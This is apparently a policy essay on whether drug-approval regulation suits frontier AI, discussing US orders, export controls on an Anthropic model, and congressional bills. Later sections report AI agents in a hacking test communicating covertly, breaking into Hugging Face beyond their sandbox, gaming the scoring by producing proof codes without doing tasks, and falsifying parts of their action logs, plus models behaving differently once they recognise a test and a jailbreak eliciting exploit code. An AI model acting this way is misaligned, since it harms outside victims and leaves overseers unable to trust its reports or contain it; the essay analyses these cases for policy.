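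The White House invited the heads of the main AI companies to the signing of the order on 21 May, but President Trump called off the ceremony that day. He told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites press reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had each spoken to the president in the hours before. The leaked draft was voluntary, though, and its strongest provision would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch.

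### The order of 2 June

On 2 June, Trump signed a slightly weaker version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to decide which of them are good enough at hacking to count as "covered". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. One clause rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

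*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, expresses doubt that the order changed much in practice, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

The choice of the NSA may matter more than the number of days. Görgen notes that the FDA is a civilian agency that makes its rules in public and must defend its decisions in court, whereas intelligence agencies keep their evaluations secret by default. A drug company can design a trial to meet the FDA's guidance, but an AI developer can't aim for a classified threshold unless officials share it. Stern's work on medical devices suggests that such uncertainty causes delay even when the standard itself is reasonable.

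### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even one who was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

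Officials' legal ground for the export controls was the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. An unnamed official also complained in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic had been unwilling to deal with the problem. A source close to the company replied that officials had given Anthropic no details and that it had never refused to fix anything.

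In its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, in which the user essentially asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company warned that recalling a model over such a finding would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set out in law.

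Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) gave a fuller account. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could write it, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5.

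If those results are right, blocking Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. But the results come from a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public and badly wanted its product back. They also cover only the technique in the report, so they would not fully reassure an official who worried that the same technique might unlock something worse.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, much as a strict drug regulator keeps some good drugs off the market. CAISI is part of the department that had imposed the controls. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

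The department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use, and to work with the government on how to release current and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

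### Cato's charge

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the result "a licensing system in disguise". It argued that nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous or later made them safe again. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI but thought the informal version was worse in some ways, because the FDA has to give technical reasons that companies can contest.

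The complaint about process is well founded. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. If so, the company passed the voluntary test and lost its market three days later over questions the test had not settled. Approval regulation is supposed to prevent this by tying the regulator's decision to the evidence the regulator requested.

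It is less clear whether the episode amounts to licensing. Other developers released models without asking for a licence, and Anthropic's case was unusual because the government had already blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This makes a political motive plausible but doesn't prove one. But Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a short list of partners approved by the government. Other companies have good reason to treat a voluntary review as compulsory after seeing one company lose its product overnight.

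Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks. It would rate each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Publishing the scale would address part of Cato's objection, although the companies writing it would also be judged by it.

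### The proposals compared

Several proposals would create a legal power to stop AI models. Senate negotiators were working on a bill in September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democrat Lori Trahan in July. Anthropic has privately sent members of Congress its own draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to hold federal charters, as national banks do (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

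Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, has made the proposal closest to drug law. He told the Guardian that before releasing a model, companies should give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that it does more good than harm, according to the Tom's Guide article *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. He compared the present approach of releasing first and suing later to thalidomide.

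The table sets these beside the June order and the European Union's AI Act, which is already law.

| Proposal or law | What it covers | Who can stop a model | On what ground | Who pays for the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Models above the NSA's hacking threshold | Nobody | None | Government |
| Senate draft | Most advanced models | Government, subject to challenge in court | Judged unsafe | Not yet public |
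| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Developer |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from the biggest developers | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Not yet public |
| Jayapal's charters | High-risk systems | Federal government, by withholding approval | Developer has not shown safety in government tests | AI companies, through charter fees |
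| Hinton's proposal | New AI models | Independent authority, by withholding approval | Developer has not shown net benefit | Developer supplies the evidence |
| EU AI Act | Models with "systemic risk" | European Commission, after release | Serious risk or breach of duties | Developer tests, public funds the regulator |

Only Jayapal's and Hinton's proposals would keep a model off the market until someone approved it. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the model goes on sale unless an official stops it, and the official has to justify doing so. Even the 1938 drug law was stricter, since a company had to wait while the FDA decided whether to object.

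According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for 90 days at a time on a full written finding, with a new finding for each renewal. Keeping a model off the market for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model, which would protect companies better but could take too long in an emergency.

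The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's threshold is almost the same. Nothing in the published accounts of the Fable 5 jailbreak comes near either threshold. The Act would also allow federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure. That might not prevent another restriction like the one in June, because Lutnick relied on a different ground, the risk of diversion to a foreign military.

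### Benefit, risk and the choice of checker

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a test that resembles the FDA's. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether they had reduced risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessors would have to consider the probability and size of both.

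Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. At a 6% chance, the expected harm is $60 billion and it fails. Assessors would have to tell a 1% chance from a 6% chance for a kind of event that has never happened, whereas a drug regulator weighs benefits against harms using results from hundreds of patients.

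The verification organisation would have no veto. It would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months, recommend corrections, and alert the secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would choose and pay the organisation, much as Boeing paid the employees who checked its aircraft. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill would require the organisation to be independent of the industry and put its licence at risk if models it has verified prove unsafe. Those rules are stronger than the ones that applied to Boeing's employees, but an organisation that depends on fees from a handful of developers will still not want to lose a client.

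The verification duty would cost little relative to the size of the developers it covers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Assessments costing $50 million a year would take up at most 1.5% of that spending. Human trials take up most of what a company spends on a successful drug.

The upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion on research but had almost no revenue would escape the bill's audits and verification. Anthropic's framework would cover it, because a developer of very large models qualifies with either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold has a similar weakness, because officials could raise it but not lower it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year,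 a model as dangerous as one that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the threshold within a year.

### Europe and the states

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to stop models but doesn't require developers to get approval before release. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue.

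American states have concentrated on disclosure and outside checks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives officials no power to block a model's release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The federal FRONTIER Act would override these laws and Illinois's SB 315 where they cover transparency, audits or incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, warns that the override is not tied to the bill's new federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, the states would still be unable to enforce their own.

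### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

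The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Two of the three senators leading the talks, John Thune and Ted Cruz, are Republicans who will lose control of the agenda in January. Anthropic's bill was still an early private draft in November. Jayapal's charter plan is still a framework without bill text and does not yet define an AI company. Hinton's proposal also has no bill.

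Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further, introducing a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on which ideas could become law. Trump prefers self-policing, and in September he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord that includes outside audits. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, the override would need votes from about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A narrow emergency power seems more likely to attract those votes than a requirement for approval before release.

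### No reward for producing evidence

As far as their published terms show, none of these proposals rewards a developer for proving that its model is safe. Drug developers earn exclusivity for their trials, and pesticide makers can charge rivals for their data. The AI proposals rely instead on duties, fines and the threat of losing market access. In its settlement with the government, Anthropic promised staff and computing power for official tests, which adds to its costs.

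The FRONTIER Act might even give a developer's competitors an advantage. The developer would have to publish its risk assessment results when it released a model, and competitors could learn from them for free. The developer could black out trade secrets, but then other companies and researchers would learn less about how to test for the same danger. Congress has offered prizes to the first companies to license certain kinds of nuclear reactor, but none of the AI proposals offers a similar reward to the first developer to work out how to test for a new danger.

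## Which parts of drug regulation fit AI

The FDA can judge a drug because it knows which molecule the company tested, who ran the trials and what kinds of harm to look for. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell listed these among the conditions for approval regulation, and thought frontier AI might not meet them yet, though it could later. Some of the conditions have since become easier to meet, but reliable testing has become harder. Drug law's early checks on experiments now look more useful for AI than a single decision before sale, and exclusivity is of little use.

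### Defining the product and finding its maker

Unlike a drug, which is the same molecule in every pharmacy, an AI model can change after release. Carpenter and Ezell point out that other people can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new examples, or build it into software that lets it act by itself. Either step can make the model more dangerous, so a regulator has to decide how much change makes a new product. Evidence is also harder to combine for a model than for a drug, because ten thousand reports about one model may cover hundreds of altered versions.

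Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both use the developer's size to decide who has the heaviest duties. A company-level rule can also cover models that the company never sells. But an approval system would still need to define what counts as a new model, because the regulator needs a specific thing to approve.

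The biggest developers are easy to find because training a frontier model costs so much. Carpenter and Ezell expected this cost to limit their number but warned that cheaper methods could let in many smaller organisations. Epoch AI, a research group, combines dozens of benchmarks into one index of capability. On that index, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the true gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, so it may be closer to eight months. In either case, a regulator could identify the company that released an open model but not everyone who later changed it.

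### Tests that a model can recognise

Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver. They can measure the damage and have enough patients to estimate how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell found nothing comparable for catastrophic harm from AI, and considered this gap perhaps the most important obstacle to approval regulation. AI testers mostly try scenarios that someone has already imagined. Stress tests of financial institutions before 2008 had the same weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

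Carpenter and Ezell also mentioned a concern that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. There is now evidence that models can often recognise a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models to sort a thousand prompts and transcripts into those from tests and those from ordinary use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting.

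This matters because models may behave differently in the two settings. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to represent a test, the model misbehaved more in some of their experiments.

A molecule cannot detect that it is in a trial, so drug regulators have never had to deal with a product that behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose an AI model does something dangerous in one real session in 100, but in only one session in 10,000 when it detects a test. Ten thousand test sessions would turn up about one case, compared with about 100 in the same number of real sessions. A larger test would not fix this, just as a larger drug trial does not correct a faulty method, because it would only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

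### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden code as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. OpenAI had reduced that model's safeguards to find out what it could do.

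OpenAI ran many copies of its models, called agents, and meant each to work alone without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents communicated with each other and attacked Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents could install software from a shared internal store, and on 8 July one of them began using it to leave messages for others. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They used leaked credentials and previously unknown security flaws to take full control of a Hugging Face server, and they obtained some private data.

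Many of the agents had impossible tasks. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had found a solution before the incident. The agents worked out how to generate the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the codes. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so they gained nothing. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had also falsified small parts of the record of their actions.

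A rule that applied only before sale would not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI was not planning to sell the model. Approval rules might even lead to more such incidents by requiring more tests of dangerous abilities. Drug law covers the testing stage with the 1962 rule that lets the FDA review and stop human trials. The AI equivalent would be a review, before hazardous tests begin, of how the developer will isolate and monitor the model.

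### Watching the tests and enforcing the limits

The FDA knows which trials are under way because companies must file their plans with it. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI with banking, where US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. CAISI, the government's AI testing unit, had about 30 staff this spring.

OpenAI did not understand its own tests in time either. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's reports would not have learned of the connection any earlier.

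Outside investigators now get more access to AI companies than they did in 2024, but on the company's terms, whereas FDA inspectors don't need an invitation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR writes that, apart from the gaps marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

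The other main obstacle Carpenter and Ezell identified was enforcement. Large training runs need huge data centres, so the companies that supply the computing power may be able to detect them. The Fable 5 episode showed that officials can take a model off the market with one letter if customers reach it through the developer's servers, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI reports in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

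An American approval rule would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but probably not for long unless other countries adopted similar rules. European drug regulators offer some precedent for that. They used to be less strict than the FDA, and Carpenter and Ezell note that they moved towards the American standard instead of starting the race to the bottom one might have expected, although the change took decades.

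### Who suffers the harm and who pays for the evidence

A dangerous drug mainly injures the people who take it. An AI model can also harm its users, for instance by giving bad medical advice, but a severe accident or attack may hurt people who never used the model. Hugging Face, for example, was not taking part in OpenAI's test.

Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm. If the harm would fall on customers who understood the risk, they would pay up to $1 billion more for the safer product, so the developer would profit by adding the safeguard. If the harm would fall on strangers, customers would pay nothing extra and the developer would lose $500 million. Certification can therefore help a drug company sell a good drug, as the lemons argument predicts, but it does less for an AI developer whose product mainly endangers strangers. This strengthens the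 case for making AI safety tests compulsory, because the market is less likely to reward developers for passing them.

Drug developers need exclusivity because rivals can copy a proven molecule cheaply. AI developers sell access to their models without giving away the underlying files, and they earn billions of dollars a year without exclusivity. Rivals catch up by building their own models. To give an AI developer exclusivity like that in drug law, the government would have to keep comparable models off the market, which would protect profits the developer did not need in order to build its model.

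AI developers may have a stronger incentive than drug companies to keep a good reputation with the regulator, because they replace their products far more often and so would need the next approval sooner.

AI tests are also cheap compared with clinical trials. METR's free model use was worth $400,000, while drug developers spend $89 million to $255 million on phase 3. For a frontier AI developer, the main burden of approval would be the delay.

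### What a six-month delay costs

New drugs have faced their first generic competitor an average of 13 years after approval. Another six months of review would take up 4% of that time, and often less, because the 1984 law extends patents to offset slow reviews. The same delay would take up half the life of an AI model that is replaced after a year. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), from the newsletter of Neil Chilson, a critic of AI licensing, puts the typical life of a model at 10 to 15 months.

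| What the delay shortens | Share lost in 30 days | Share lost in six months |
|---|---|---|
| A drug's 13 years before generics | 0.6% | 4% |
| A model's 15 months before replacement | 7% | 40% |
| A model's 12 months before replacement | 8% | 50% |
| A model's 10 months before replacement | 10% | 60% |
| A seven-week lead over rival models | 61% | 100% |

The last row uses Epoch AI's index, on which 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days. Epoch AI treats any rise in the index as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error, so the leads that customers noticed were probably longer. A model can also keep earning money after a rival overtakes it.

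The percentages apply to a company that waits while its rivals do not. If the regulator delays every model by six months, each one still gets a full year on the market, because its replacement is late too. Developers lose six months of revenue once, instead of half the revenue from every model. Users would always be six months behind. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances 14 points a year on its index, so they would be about 7 points behind, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An official who can delay only one developer's models has great power over that developer, even without refusing any of them.

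Foreign and open-weight developers might not wait for approval. If open models kept their four-month lag while an American regulator held each closed model for six months, people could download an equally capable open model two months before the closed one went on sale. The regulator would be delaying the closed model, which its developer can monitor and switch off.

### Evidence that companies would not produce by themselves

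The best argument for requiring approval is that it produces knowledge. The AI Now Institute, drawing on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, describes how the FDA made companies invest in research and helped create a field of expertise about drugs. The agency also analyses companies' data itself and sometimes contradicts their conclusions. AI companies have reasons to keep such information private. If they had to document how they build and test their models, outside auditors could check more of their claims, and investigators would have records to examine after an accident.

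A government could require the same documents without having the power to refuse approval, as the European Union largely does. But drug companies' record on follow-up studies suggests that a company is much more likely to finish an awkward or expensive test if it can't sell the product until the test is done.

AI Now also wants developers to show what benefits their systems bring. This part of drug law transfers less easily to AI because, as AI Now acknowledges, developers of general-purpose models rarely make claims specific enough to test. Customers can also try a model and see whether it writes working software, whereas a patient can't easily tell whether a pill prevents heart attacks. The case for requiring proof of benefit is stronger for particular uses, such as screening job applicants, where applicants bear the consequences of a system the employer chose.

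Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a full approval scheme, modelled mainly on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training any model above a computing threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how the developer may deploy the model and what safeguards the developer must keep. Salvador argues that this suits AI because developers already follow a standard sequence of steps and few companies can afford to train such models. Controls that begin before training would also protect against theft and could have applied to OpenAI's internal model.

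Salvador cites American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths between 2010 and 2024 as evidence. That count excludes the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Aviation also became safe through decades of accident investigations, and Salvador accepts that AI still lacks a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments to test them.

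AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* takes this objection further, arguing that developers can't predict or eliminate their own models' errors, so a government certificate would offer at most a false sense of security. The objection is serious if models behave better in tests than in use. But it is easier to show that a model can do something dangerous than that it never will. A regulator could therefore refuse a model that had carried out a dangerous attack in a test, even if no one yet knew how to certify a model as safe.

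### Incumbents, politics and delayed benefits

Chilson argues in a newsletter that large companies can afford lawyers and withstand delays, while startups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't. Evidence from other industries supports this. Drug development became more concentrated after 1962, and new firms entered when the FDA relaxed its rules for some medical devices. An AI law could limit the harm to smaller developers by covering only the largest ones, as the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties do. Smaller developers would be at risk again if officials later lowered the threshold or required approval from every company that builds on a frontier model.

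The Cato Institute warns that an AI regulator would probably punish companies the government dislikes, and that the risk is especially high for products people use to express opinions. The delay calculation supports this warning, because a developer can lose its lead if approval is delayed by a few months. But officials used export controls against Anthropic without any approval law. A statute with published standards, deadlines and court appeals could make favouritism harder than it is now.

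The newsletter also argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because it could slow the whole economy. It uses beta blockers as its example of the harm delay can cause. The FDA approved propranolol, a beta blocker, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978.

However, people waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one, while patients waiting for the first treatment for a disease have nothing. Suppose a new model would bring $50 billion of benefits a year, and its predecessor already provides four fifths of them. A six-month delay then costs $5 billion, instead of the $25 billion it would cost if there were no older model. If the new model could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, the delay is worthwhile if the review lowers the chance of one by more than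 half a percentage point. Nobody can yet measure such small changes in risk, so neither side can settle the argument with numbers.

The newsletter's constitutional objection may be harder to answer. The newsletter argues that models produce speech, so requiring approval resembles censorship before publication. A rule limited to hacking or weapons would probably have a better chance in court than one covering all model output.

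### Staged release, planned changes and incident reports

Drug trials test a drug on a few dozen people before giving it to hundreds. AI developers already do something similar when they give selected partners a model first, and the June order encourages this. Salvador's deployment cards would make the conditions of release binding. Even Chilson's newsletter, which opposes approval rules, accepts that defenders against hacking should get powerful tools early.

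A limited release can reveal common faults. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 sessions, a million sessions with partners should reveal about ten cases. A limited release reveals much less about misuse, because developers choose partners they trust not to attack anyone. Its main value against hacking is to give defenders time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Early access therefore helps only if software makers deliver their fixes quickly.

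Frequent updates create a different problem. Salvador proposes that developers forecast a model's abilities before training and check them at intervals, so that an unexpected jump would show up early. Regulators could also borrow from the FDA's change plans for medical software, though extending these to general-purpose models is an extrapolation. A plan might let a developer release updates without a new review as long as the model solved fewer than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, so minor updates would not be held up for long. But an updated model could pass that test and still be better at designing a biological weapon than the previous version, so a plan like this suits small changes to an approved model better than a new model.

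Incident reporting may be the easiest part of drug regulation to apply to AI, because it does not require anyone to predict the harm. The EU's AI Act already obliges developers to report serious incidents, but the scope of that duty is unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and has not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. After the Hugging Face attack, a reporting rule should clearly cover accidents during testing as well as those involving released models.

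Reports alone may not reveal what caused an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests shorter ones first to give the public the basic facts. Aviation investigators can investigate without the manufacturer's permission, and an AI law could give AI investigators the same right.

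### Shared costs, purchase commitments and liability

Pesticide companies that rely on a rival's test data have to help pay for it. Applying this rule to AI is an extrapolation. Two companies selling the same pesticide can use the same results, but testing one AI model provides little information about another, so developers can share the testing method instead. If a new test for a dangerous ability costs $30 million to create and five developers use it, each could pay $6 million. At present, the first developer would pay the full amount.

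A shared test would also become less reliable over time, because developers may train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and models may learn to recognise them. So a regular fee to fund new tests would probably work better than a single payment. The FDA's user fees are a precedent, though the money should not depend on whether the testers approve a model.

Governments could extend the purchase commitments they have used for vaccines to AI safety tools that don't yet exist. They have little reason to guarantee sales of faster models, because private customers already pay for those, but a reliable way to detect models that deliberately underperform in tests has fewer buyers. If developing one would cost $50 million and had a one in four chance of success, a prize would have to be at least $200 million for the expected payout to cover the cost. A government could also refuse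 to buy from developers that lack good safety evidence, as Medicare refused to pay for most use of aducanumab. This would have less effect on a company that earns most of its revenue from other customers.

Liability fits the problem of harm to outsiders because it makes the developer pay for damage that its customers would ignore. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes limited harm but could have caused a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack had an identifiable victim and a detailed record, so a lawsuit could work in a case like that.

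Lawsuits work less well against the largest risks, because bankruptcy limits what even a large company can pay, as it does for small device makers. A company with $100 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm imposes an expected cost of $10 billion on others but can expect to pay only $1 billion. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap only by as much as insurers were willing to cover. Approval could reduce some of the remaining risk, as long as it did not also protect developers from lawsuits, as it does the makers of many high-risk medical devices. Giving AI developers that protection while models can still detect when they are being tested would weaken the incentive to look for dangers the regulator had missed.
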